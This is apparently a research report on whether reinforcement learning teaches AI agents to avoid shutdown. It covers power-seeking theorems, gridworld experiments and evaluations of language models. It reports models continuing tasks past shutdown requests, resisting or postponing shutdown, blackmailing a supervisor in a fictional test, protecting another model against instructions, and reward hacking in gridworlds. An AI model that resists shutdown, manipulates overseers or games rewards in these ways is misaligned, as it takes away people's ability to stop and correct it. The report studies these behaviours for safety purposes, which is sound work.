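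The general theorem compares two actions that lead to separate regions. If the paths available in one region include a relabelled copy of all those in the other, then entering the first region is optimal under at least as many assignments of reward as entering the second. Shutdown is usually a single state that leads only to itself, so most alternatives offer at least as many paths.

Turner and colleagues describe this advantage as *power*, the return an agent can expect from a state if it doesn't yet know what the rewards will be:

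Power(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × the average of (the best return from s − the reward in s)

If each state's reward is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, the power of the shutdown state is ½, the average of a single draw. At the fork, an agent that could still choose among the three rooms would have a power of ¾, the average of the best of three draws. The theorems apply to an agent that acts optimally for its reward and don't model how training gives an agent one goal instead of another.

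In 2023, Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar tried to include training in their model, which Thorstad (2026) describes in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. The agent learns a reward function that leads to optimal behaviour in every state it visited during training. Many reward functions meet this condition, because they can give any values to unvisited states. Krakovna and Kramar assume that the agent is equally likely to have learned any of them. The agent then reaches a new state, where it can shut down or move to other unvisited states.

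The argument relies on swapping two rewards. Suppose the learned function gives 5 points per step in the shutdown state and 2 at a charging station where the agent can stay, with no reward on the way. The agent shuts down. A second function swaps the two numbers and fits the training data just as well. If the station takes three more steps to reach than shutdown, the agent now prefers to stay on whenever γ³ is more than 0.4, which means a discount factor γ above about 0.74. So if the agent values later rewards enough, each function that leads to shutdown has a swapped version that leads to staying on. With nine such stations it has nine swapped versions, and the chance of shutdown falls to about one in ten.

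Thorstad rejects the assumption that all these functions are equally likely. He argues that people who have learned not to steal garden snakes are unlikely to steal an albino snake, even if they have never come across one. Trained systems also learn features that carry over to new cases, so training makes some ways of extending the reward much more likely than others. Listing more bad options doesn't make a well-trained agent more likely to choose one.

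Thorstad makes a similar objection to Turner and colleagues. An agent acts on the goals it has, not on rearrangements of them, so the number of rearrangements that favour staying on doesn't show how likely training is to produce one. To show how much the count depends on the description, he replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large group of connected states that the agent can never leave and where it does something harmless, such as counting sheep. The theorem then favours entering Dreamland.

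In the three-room example, replacing the single shutdown state with nine inactive states would raise the share of assignments that favour shutdown from a quarter to three-quarters, at least for a patient agent. If an agent wouldn't care whether there were one or nine inactive states, the original count is weak evidence of how it would behave.

This criticism seems right about the counting arguments. Giving every reward function an equal chance is a choice about how to describe ignorance, and it doesn't follow from any fact about training. Thorstad does accept a weaker concern, that current training may give agents little experience of shutdown requests and that more of it would improve safety. He also objects that avoiding shutdown doesn't amount to disempowering humanity. That objection matters for arguments about existential risk but not for this report, which is about avoiding shutdown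 itself.

His point about generalisation also supports the argument for learned interruption avoidance. The theorems concern agents whose training includes nothing relevant to shutdown, whereas the learner in the warehouse repeatedly loses up to 100 points when it is interrupted. If what an agent learns about garden snakes carries over to albino snakes, what it learns about one switch that loses it points might well carry over to another. This inference doesn't require assuming that rewards are equally likely.

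However, an agent could carry over the wrong behavior from training. Thorstad describes an experiment in which an agent trained to open chests with keys went on to collect keys and ignore the chests once keys were plentiful. A warehouse agent might similarly learn to press anything that looks like a button, so that it pressed useless buttons and missed a switch that looked like a door. Thorstad notes that many examples of this kind involve very simple systems, and he expects broader training to make the mistakes rarer. An agent that made fewer of these mistakes could be better at avoiding interruption.

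Elliott Thornley published another theorem in 2024 that doesn't rely on counting. It applies to an agent that can prevent the press of a shutdown button, leave the button alone or press it itself. Under six assumptions, most of them standard conditions on rational choice, an agent that prefers what would happen if the button stayed unpressed will prevent the press. One assumption is that the agent cares only about the results of tampering, not about tampering itself.

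Thorstad replies that a request to shut down changes the situation. An agent might treat the request as evidence that continuing would cause harm, as in *The Off-Switch Game*, or its goals might include respecting the request. Both are possible for an agent that has learned something about what people want, but neither applies to a warehouse planner that aims only to earn 50 points at the goal and take as few steps as possible, because the request contains no information about either aim.

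Engineers can also train against a preference for staying in operation. Carissa Cullen and colleagues did this in 2026 with agents that collect coins in gridworlds, where pressing a button delays the end of the game. As Thorstad explains, their reward encourages an agent to choose at random between shorter and longer games and to collect as many coins as possible in either. The agents came close to the best possible scores on both measures. This shows that an agent can plan for a task without preferring more time, if the reward removes that preference.

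Thorstad objects that such agents give up coins. If the short game yields one coin and the long game two, an agent that picks each half the time averages 1.5 coins instead of 2. A developer who chooses agents by total coins would therefore select against this neutrality, just as ranking by total points would favour the warehouse button.

Whether a learned planner will treat interruption as undesirable in new situations therefore depends on its training. It plausibly will if interruptions often reduced its reward during training and nothing taught it to accept them. The shutdown theorems don't show that this is likely.

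### Following one learner from habit to flexible avoidance

None of the experiments described so far followed a single learner as it went from habitually avoiding one switch to flexibly avoiding many. Leike and colleagues' agents learned to avoid interruption but trained in only one warehouse. The Sokoban networks learned to plan, but nobody interrupted them. Krueger and colleagues varied the strength of selection in tasks without a switch.

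A single experiment could combine these parts. The researchers would train networks with a recurrent memory, such as DRCs, in warehouses where interruption freezes the agent. One group would train in one warehouse, another in 100 and a third in 100,000. The more varied groups' warehouses would contain buttons, levers and plugs that disable the interruption mechanism, some only after several steps. A light would show whether the mechanism was on, and a sign would give the chance of interruption. The researchers would save a copy of each network every million steps, as Bush and colleagues did, and test the copies without further training.

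Researchers could test whether a copy weighs consequences by changing the length of the detour. An agent that computes its expected points should stop using the switch once the detour reaches 142p extra steps, even for values of p not seen in training. If training used interruption chances between 20 and 60 per cent, the agent should accept a 6-step detour when the chance is 5 per cent but refuse an 8-step one. An agent that treats the interruption tile as a wall would take both detours.

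In another test, the warehouse would contain a familiar button that no longer worked and a door that the agent had never been able to use as a switch. At the start of the episode, the agent would see that closing the door turned off the light and pressing the button did not, and would then start again with the light on. A copy with only a habit would go to the button, while one that had learned what switches do, not just what they look like, would close the door.

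The researchers would also look inside the network for the agent's prediction of whether it would freeze on the tile. If a probe could read that prediction, they could change it and see whether the agent then walked straight through. They would also make random changes of the same size to measure how much of the effect came from disturbing the network at all.

Two comparison groups would help to explain the result. One would train in the same 100,000 warehouses without interruptions, and the researchers would not show it how freezing works until the test. If its copies also closed the door, the ability to plan would be enough to explain the behavior, and past interruptions would matter less than argued. The other group would consist of Q-learners trained under overrides, with the executed moves in the log, and half of them would also undergo population-based training. If only that half learned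 to use the switches, that would show that the outer loop made an incentive affect behavior when the learning rule alone did not.

If the five-step argument is right, early copies in the most varied group should go to the useless button, while later ones should close the door and refuse detours that aren't worth taking. The expectation of freezing should become readable at about the same time as the later behavior appears. If the late copies still went to the button, more varied training would only have given them a broader habit.

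## Shutdown avoidance in language models trained by reinforcement learning

Large language models get roughly the varied training that the five-step argument requires. Developers first train them to predict text and imitate good answers, then apply reinforcement learning, usually a policy-gradient method, to a wide range of problems in mathematics, programming and software tool use. Often a program checks the result and gives a reward only if the result is correct. A model that stops halfway gets no reward, so training can strengthen any tendency that helps it finish tasks, including working around obstacles.

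If a model treats a shutdown as one more obstacle, it may avoid interruption without any preference for staying on. That would resemble the warehouse agent's habit, except that the warehouse agent lost reward because people interrupted it. Hardly anyone outside the companies knows whether operators interrupted the language models during training, or how much reward the models lost as a result. The models may instead have learned to get around other obstacles, such as a failed command or a missing file, and carried that behaviour over to shutdowns.

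### A shutdown before the work is done

Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish of Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, tested 13 language models in more than 100,000 trials (*Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, 2026). In each trial, a model had a simple task to complete in an environment with a shutdown mechanism. Thorstad describes the task as a list of maths problems. Partway through, the model learned that asking for the next problem would shut it down. A trial counted as resistance if the model still answered later problems.

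OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted shutdown in 88 to 95 per cent of trials when they were given no instruction about it. When the user's message told them to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 0 per cent for GPT-5, 2 per cent for o3 and 72 per cent for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 67 per cent when the message added that this applied even if the task was unfinished, and to 2 per cent when the message gave the shutdown priority over every other instruction.

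Models were also consistently less likely to obey the instruction when it was in the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before the user's message. This is surprising because developers generally want models to give the system prompt more weight. The highest rate of interference under an explicit instruction not to interfere was 97 per cent, with a confidence interval of 96 to 98. Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* gives the same figure for Grok 4, up from 93 per cent before Palisade made the instruction stricter. The stricter wording was presumably in the system prompt, since similar wording in the user's message had almost eliminated the behaviour.

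Thorstad thinks these results provide little evidence about catastrophic risk. The experiment used a single task that involved no serious harm, and most of the resistance that persisted despite an instruction to allow shutdown came from one of the 13 models. These are fair objections. Without that instruction, though, three leading models usually kept working past a shutdown that nobody had asked them to prevent, and this result matters more for learned interruption avoidance.

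### Persistence, self-preservation or ambiguity

The models may have learned from reward to persist at tasks, they may value their own continued operation, or they may not have understood which instruction took priority. Of these three main explanations, Palisade Research leans towards the first, and suggests that current training produces models that "go hard" at tasks and are therefore less interruptible. But Landymore, in *Research Paper Finds That Top AI Systems Are Developing a “Survival Drive”*, quotes Palisade's admission that "we don't have robust explanations" for the resistance.

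Interpretability researchers at Google DeepMind tested the third explanation in a similar environment. *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* describes a task in which Gemini 2.5 Pro had to request maths problems one at a time and submit all its answers at the end. The third problem came with a notice that the next request would shut the machine down, so complying meant losing the chance to submit. The researchers ran 1,000 episodes of each version.

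| Version of the task | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| The user warns of a possible shutdown and tells the model to comply | 84% |
| The user also gives shutdown priority and tells the model to keep requesting problems | 100% |
| The user adds that a newer model will replace it after it is wiped | 100% |
| The shutdown comes only after the model has submitted its answers | 100% |

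For the first row, the researchers counted any action other than an immediate request for the next problem as a failure, including an attempt to submit early or save work. Gemini's 7 per cent therefore does not mean that it sabotaged the other 93 per cent of episodes. Palisade, by contrast, counted only successful interference.

The wording that worked for Gemini also eliminated resistance in o3 and o4-mini over 500 episodes. No failures in 1,000 episodes is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3 per cent. The third version put the shutdown first and, at the same time, told the model how to comply, because Gemini had sometimes tried to accept a shutdown by no longer issuing any commands. The rise from 84 to 100 per cent therefore doesn't show how much of the problem was uncertainty about priorities.

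Gemini's written reasoning suggests that there was also confusion about whether the shutdown notice was part of the puzzle. The reasoning raised this possibility in a third of the failures without a warning. There were fewer failures with the warning, but the possibility came up in 89 per cent of them.

Palisade's researchers reply that ambiguity can't fully explain the resistance. Their clearer instructions usually reduced resistance but didn't eliminate it, and ambiguity doesn't explain why an instruction worked less well in the system prompt. They also tried harder maths problems, in case the easy ones had made the task look like a trick, and found almost no difference. They caution against treating a model's written reasoning as a reliable account of why it acted. Google DeepMind tried Palisade's clearer instructions in its own environment and confirmed that they worked less well than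 DeepMind's instructions.

A model can have a tendency to avoid shutdown even if an explicit instruction overrides it. A commenter on Google DeepMind's post argued that the models may recognise that staying on helps them finish the task, but give more weight to an explicit order. One of the researchers replied by distinguishing between narrow and general *instrumental convergence*, the idea that many different goals give an agent reason to want the same means. In the narrow case, a model avoids shutdown because being shut down would stop it from completing the task it has just received. In the general case, training has given the model a tendency to preserve itself whatever the task. The researcher thought the narrow case explained everything in the experiment. The commenter replied that an agent that rediscovers the value of staying on in every new task is dangerous enough.

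The last row of the table supports the narrow explanation. A model that aimed to keep itself running would have as much reason to avoid a shutdown after submitting its answers as before, but all three models complied every time once they had submitted. The behaviour also seems less like the frozen table's detour, which continues when there is nothing left to gain. The models may have learned from reward to pursue task completion, but they seem to work out from the current situation how a shutdown would affect their chance of finishing.

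Task persistence explains other experiments less well. Thorstad describes one in which Claude 4 learned from fictional emails that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair, and it used the affair to blackmail the supervisor. Fortune (2026) reports that researchers in California gave seven models a task that would lead to the shutdown of another model. All seven acted to protect the other model, against their instructions. Persisting at the assigned task would have favoured the shutdown, and the models' own operation was not at stake. They may have learned this behaviour from stories about loyalty or threatened machines, in which case reinforcement learning need not be the source.

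### Shutdown requests during programming work

Contrived puzzles make these explanations hard to separate. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) instead cut off recordings of programming work, inserted a shutdown request and observed what a model did next. The model could stop, postpone the shutdown, refuse it, or ask to have the request's digital signature checked first. They tested seven models on 50 tasks from each of three collections, with six kinds of request at ten positions, totaling 63,000 trials.

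Models failed to comply in 0.8 per cent of trials on SWE-bench Verified, a set of bugs to fix in real software, and in 3.6 per cent on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks. The rate was 1.4 per cent on SWE-chat, which contains real conversations between developers and coding agents. These rates are far below Palisade's, but the tests differ too much to show that newer models are safer. Grok 4.6, for example, failed to comply in 0.4 per cent of the Terminal-Bench trials, but it was not run on Palisade's maths task in this study.

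Much of the difference may come from the signature check. In a smaller set of runs, Biyani and colleagues sent the same requests as plain text that the model could not verify. They also hid shutdown requests in files and query results that the model read while working, and the correct response to these was to ignore them. The table gives the results on Terminal-Bench.

| Model | Fails to stop, with signature check | Fails to stop, without check | Stops on a hidden request |
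|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |

Fable 5 ignored nearly a quarter of the unverified requests to stop but complied with every verifiable one, which looks like caution about forged instructions. Gemini 3.1 Pro nearly always stopped, but it also stopped for most of the forged requests. A test that gives the model no way to check the sender therefore counts some sensible caution as resistance to shutdown.

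Caution can't explain all of it, because some models confirmed the signature and still carried on. On SWE-chat, 61 per cent of the failures came after a successful check. In one case Kimi verified a scheduled shutdown and then postponed it, because "the task fix is complete and unsubmitted". Another model sorted the responses by the reason they gave:

| Stated reason, as a share of failures | SWE-bench | Terminal-Bench | SWE-chat |
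|---|---|---|---|
| The request looks suspicious | 7.8% | 38.6% | 20.7% |
| The task comes first | 12.0% | 22.0% | 25.8% |
| The work is nearly finished | 14.4% | 5.4% | 8.0% |
| None given | 52.1% | 23.9% | 9.1% |

The published breakdown has no separate category for self-preservation, so any statements about it would be among the 8 to 17 per cent labelled "other". On Terminal-Bench, the failure rate was 3.6 per cent. Putting the task first accounts for 22 per cent of those failures, or about one in 125 of all trials. Biyani and colleagues don't claim that these stated reasons reveal the underlying cause.

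The effect of different requests is better evidence, since it doesn't depend on what the models wrote. Telling the models that the team had cancelled the task and would not use the changes produced the fewest failures in all three collections, with 0.3 per cent on SWE-chat compared with 2.7 per cent for a plain order to stop. This resembles the experiments in which researchers spoiled a rat's food. The models stopped working towards the outcome once it was worthless, as one would expect if they had been persisting for the sake of the task. Authority probably matters as well, because a request from a "human overseer" produced nearly as few failures on SWE-chat, at 0.4 per cent.

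If models persist because reward is near, failures should also become more common towards the end of a task. The failure rate on SWE-bench rose from 0.3 per cent near the start to 1.2 per cent near the end, but on Terminal-Bench failures were most common in the middle, and on SWE-chat the rate hardly changed. Part of the Terminal-Bench pattern comes from Qwen, which was much more suspicious of early requests.

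The experiment measures whether a model stops when told to, but not whether it would make the request less likely, as the warehouse agent does when it presses the button. Biyani and colleagues note that an agent that manipulated its operator into never asking for a shutdown would get a perfect score. They also tested only goals given in the prompt, so a model with a goal acquired in training might behave differently.

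### The same model before and after reinforcement learning

None of these experiments shows what reinforcement learning contributed, because each tests finished models. An early hint comes from a 2023 questionnaire study by Ethan Perez and colleagues, in which models expressed a stronger preference for avoiding shutdown after more reinforcement learning from human feedback, as Davaripour (2026) recounts in *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B*. That method rewards answers people like and need not reward finishing tasks. Davaripour, whose own test also used a choice between two written answers, warns that such choices don't establish a motive.

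In *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (2025), Yufei He and colleagues asked whether language models trained by reinforcement learning are more likely to pursue instrumental goals. Their benchmark, InstrumentalEval, has 76 tasks in six groups: evading shutdown, hacking, self-copying, hiding unwanted behaviour, deception and strategically appearing aligned. Comparing separately built models can't settle the question, because they also differ in size, data and earlier training.

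Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, avoided that problem by running the benchmark on 16 saved copies of one model, OLMo-3-7B-Think. Its developers had released copies from each of three training stages. The model was first trained to imitate example answers (supervised fine-tuning), then trained on pairs of better and worse answers (DPO), and finally trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable solutions. A second language model, GPT-4o, judged whether each response showed instrumental reasoning.

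| Copy of the model | Responses judged instrumental | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| After supervised fine-tuning | 25.0% | 16–36% |
| After DPO | 38.2% | 28–49% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 46.1% | 34–58% |
| Step 450 | 35.5% | 25–46% |
| Step 800 | 22.4% | 13–32% |
| Final release | 11.8% | 5–20% |

Alparslan and colleagues describe this as an early rise followed by a fall, but most of the rise happened during DPO, before reinforcement learning began. The nine copies from steps 50 to 450 average 38.0 per cent, almost the same as after DPO, and the peak at step 200 is a single copy between two much lower ones. The measurement is also weakest at the peak, where a second judge agreed with GPT-4o on only 55 per cent of responses, compared with 88 per cent for the final release.

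The evidence for the later fall is stronger. Between supervised fine-tuning and the final release, 13 tasks stopped producing instrumental responses and 3 started. The abstract and the main text give different p-values for this drop, but all are below 0.05. In a larger model of the same family, the rate fell from 35.5 to 22.4 per cent between the same two stages, although nobody tested the versions in between.

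The fall could be exaggerated because the researchers cut every response off at 1,024 tokens, or very roughly 750 words. Models of this kind often write much longer reasoning before they answer. If reinforcement learning made that reasoning longer, the judge would have seen fewer finished answers, and so fewer plans, from the later copies.

Even if the fall is real, it is weak evidence about the warehouse mechanism. As far as the paper describes it, OLMo's reinforcement learning rewarded correct answers to separate problems, and Alparslan and colleagues point out that such tasks give little direct incentive for self-preservation. A model that is never interrupted in training never loses reward to interruption, so it cannot learn from such losses. The benchmark also scores what a model writes about a scenario, not what it does with a real shutdown mechanism. The result is evidence against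 the idea that any reinforcement learning steadily increases instrumental behaviour, but it does not show what happens when training consists of long tasks that can be interrupted.

Outsiders can't make even this comparison for the leading commercial models. Çağatan and Zhao (2026) note in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* that proprietary training recipes make it impossible to isolate the effect of optimizing reward. Nobody outside xAI can tell whether Grok 4 resisted more than GPT-5 because it had more reinforcement learning, different training data or less training to accept shutdown. Outsiders also can't find out how developers scored training runs that hit a time limit, a choice that alone decided whether the warehouse agent learned to press the button. The companies could answer these questions by testing saved copies of their own models, as Alparslan and colleagues did with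 OLMo.

### The warehouse as text

Çağatan and Zhao took a more direct approach and turned the gridworlds of Leike and colleagues into text. Each model saw the grid as a pattern of symbols, together with its available moves and its last four steps. The prompt didn't explain the goal, the rewards or the symbols, and an episode ended after 50 steps. In the off-switch gridworld, four models got these average scores:

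| Model | Reward the agent receives | Hidden safety score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | −46.6 | −45.9 |
| GPT-5-mini | −33.4 | −17.8 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | −8.9 | 30.4 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | −1.6 | 41.3 |

An agent that always walks straight to the goal has a hidden score of 42, because that score excludes interrupted episodes. With the 50-step limit, its average reward is −4. Qwen3-235B-Thinking came close to both figures, so it appears to behave like an agent that doesn't interfere with its off switch.

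Çağatan and Zhao read the model's reasoning and found that it had mistaken the interruption tile, marked with the letter I, for an item to collect. It walked onto the tile on purpose and, after being frozen, concluded that the item "must have been picked up". It behaved safely because of this mistake, and a different letter on the tile might have changed its route. The GPT models' low scores are also poor evidence of avoidance, because a score near −46 means that the agent spent almost every episode wandering without reaching the goal.

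Çağatan and Zhao also trained smaller Qwen models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, using GRPO, a policy-gradient reinforcement learning method that samples several attempts from the same start and reinforces those that did better than the others. Because of cost, they trained on only four of the nine gridworlds. The off-switch task was not among them, so these results don't show whether reward would teach a language model to press the button.

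The four gridworlds they did use give some idea of what might happen. In a boat race that rewards the agent for crossing arrows, the models learned to step back and forth over one arrow without completing laps. The larger models earned about 22 points while their hidden score stayed near 0. The untrained models showed no such gap, so the training produced it. In another gridworld, the smaller models learned to walk into water, which ends the episode, apparently because they mistook it for the goal. Every step carried a penalty, so ending the episode early lost fewer points than a long search, and GRPO reinforced it.

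In the off-switch task, GRPO would reinforce pressing the button if the model ever tried it, because that route earns 38 points and the direct route averages −4. But Çağatan and Zhao found that their models settled on the first rewarding strategy they came across, and prompts that encouraged exploration only delayed this. A model trained in the warehouse might therefore keep taking the direct route because it had never tried the button, and its high safety score would again be misleading.

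### Rewards for neutrality about episode length

If reward can teach a model to prefer longer episodes, a different reward might remove the preference. This is the aim of the reward that Cullen, Thornley and colleagues gave their coin-collecting agents, and they also tried it on language models. The reward, called DReST, makes an agent repeat the same task many times, 32 in their experiments. In each round the agent can choose between a short and a long episode. For collecting a coin of value c in round i, it receives

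λ^(n − (i − 1)/k) · c/m

Here m is the most the agent could have collected in an episode of the length it chose. Dividing by m removes the advantage of the longer episode. If the best short episode yields one coin and the best long one yields two, both count as a full score. The first factor discourages the agent from choosing the same length repeatedly. In that factor, λ is a number between 0 and 1, n is the number of times the agent has already chosen this length, and k is the number of lengths available.

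Suppose λ is 0.9 and the agent has chosen the long episode nine times in a row. In the tenth round the factor is 0.9^4.5, or 0.62, for another long episode and 0.9^−4.5, or 1.61, for a short one. The rounds look identical to the agent, so it can't alternate. Its best policy is to choose a length at random, with equal probability, and then collect as much as possible within it. The hope is that an agent trained this way will have no preference between stopping early and stopping late, and so will not give anything up to delay its shutdown.

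Cullen and colleagues trained the gridworld agents with A2C and PPO for 100 million steps. In new gridworlds, the agents scored about 0.75 for neutrality, where 1 means an even split between the two episode lengths. If the split were the same in every gridworld, a score of 0.75 would mean choosing one length nearly four times as often as the other. The agents also collected more of the coins available at the chosen length than agents trained with an ordinary reward, by 11 per cent with PPO and 18 per cent with A2C.

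The two language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, were trained on written choices between better and worse episodes of each length. The probability Qwen assigned to the long episodes fell from 0.995 before training to 0.487 afterwards. After training, both models almost never chose the worse episode of either length.

A harder test measured whether the models would give up points to influence when they were shut down, a choice their training had not covered. Suppose a model has an even chance of a short episode worth 4 points or a long one worth 10, an average of 7. Interfering raises the chance of the long episode to 90 per cent but makes every episode worth one point less, which brings the average to 8.4. A model that maximises its expected score will interfere, but one that is neutral about episode length will not, because interfering lowers its score in an episode of either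 length.

Across 500 prompts of this kind, the mean probability of influencing shutdown fell from 0.62 to 0.30 in Qwen and from 0.42 to 0.23 in Llama. A fully neutral model would be at zero, so the training weakened the preference but did not remove it. In an earlier version, in which a smaller Llama model could influence a human overseer, the rate fell from 91 to 47 per cent. Llama also overgeneralised from the training, becoming less likely to influence shutdown even when this would have improved its score in episodes of both lengths.

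How often the remaining probability leads a model to influence shutdown depends on how the model chooses its answers. Cullen and colleagues read the probabilities directly from the models rather than sampling answers. After training, influencing shutdown was the most probable option on fewer than 1 per cent of prompts, down from 59 per cent in Qwen and 53 per cent in Llama, so a model that always gives its most probable answer would almost never interfere. Developers often have models sample their answers instead, and Qwen would then interfere about three times in ten. At that rate, the probability that it would interfere at least once in ten independent chances is 97 per cent.
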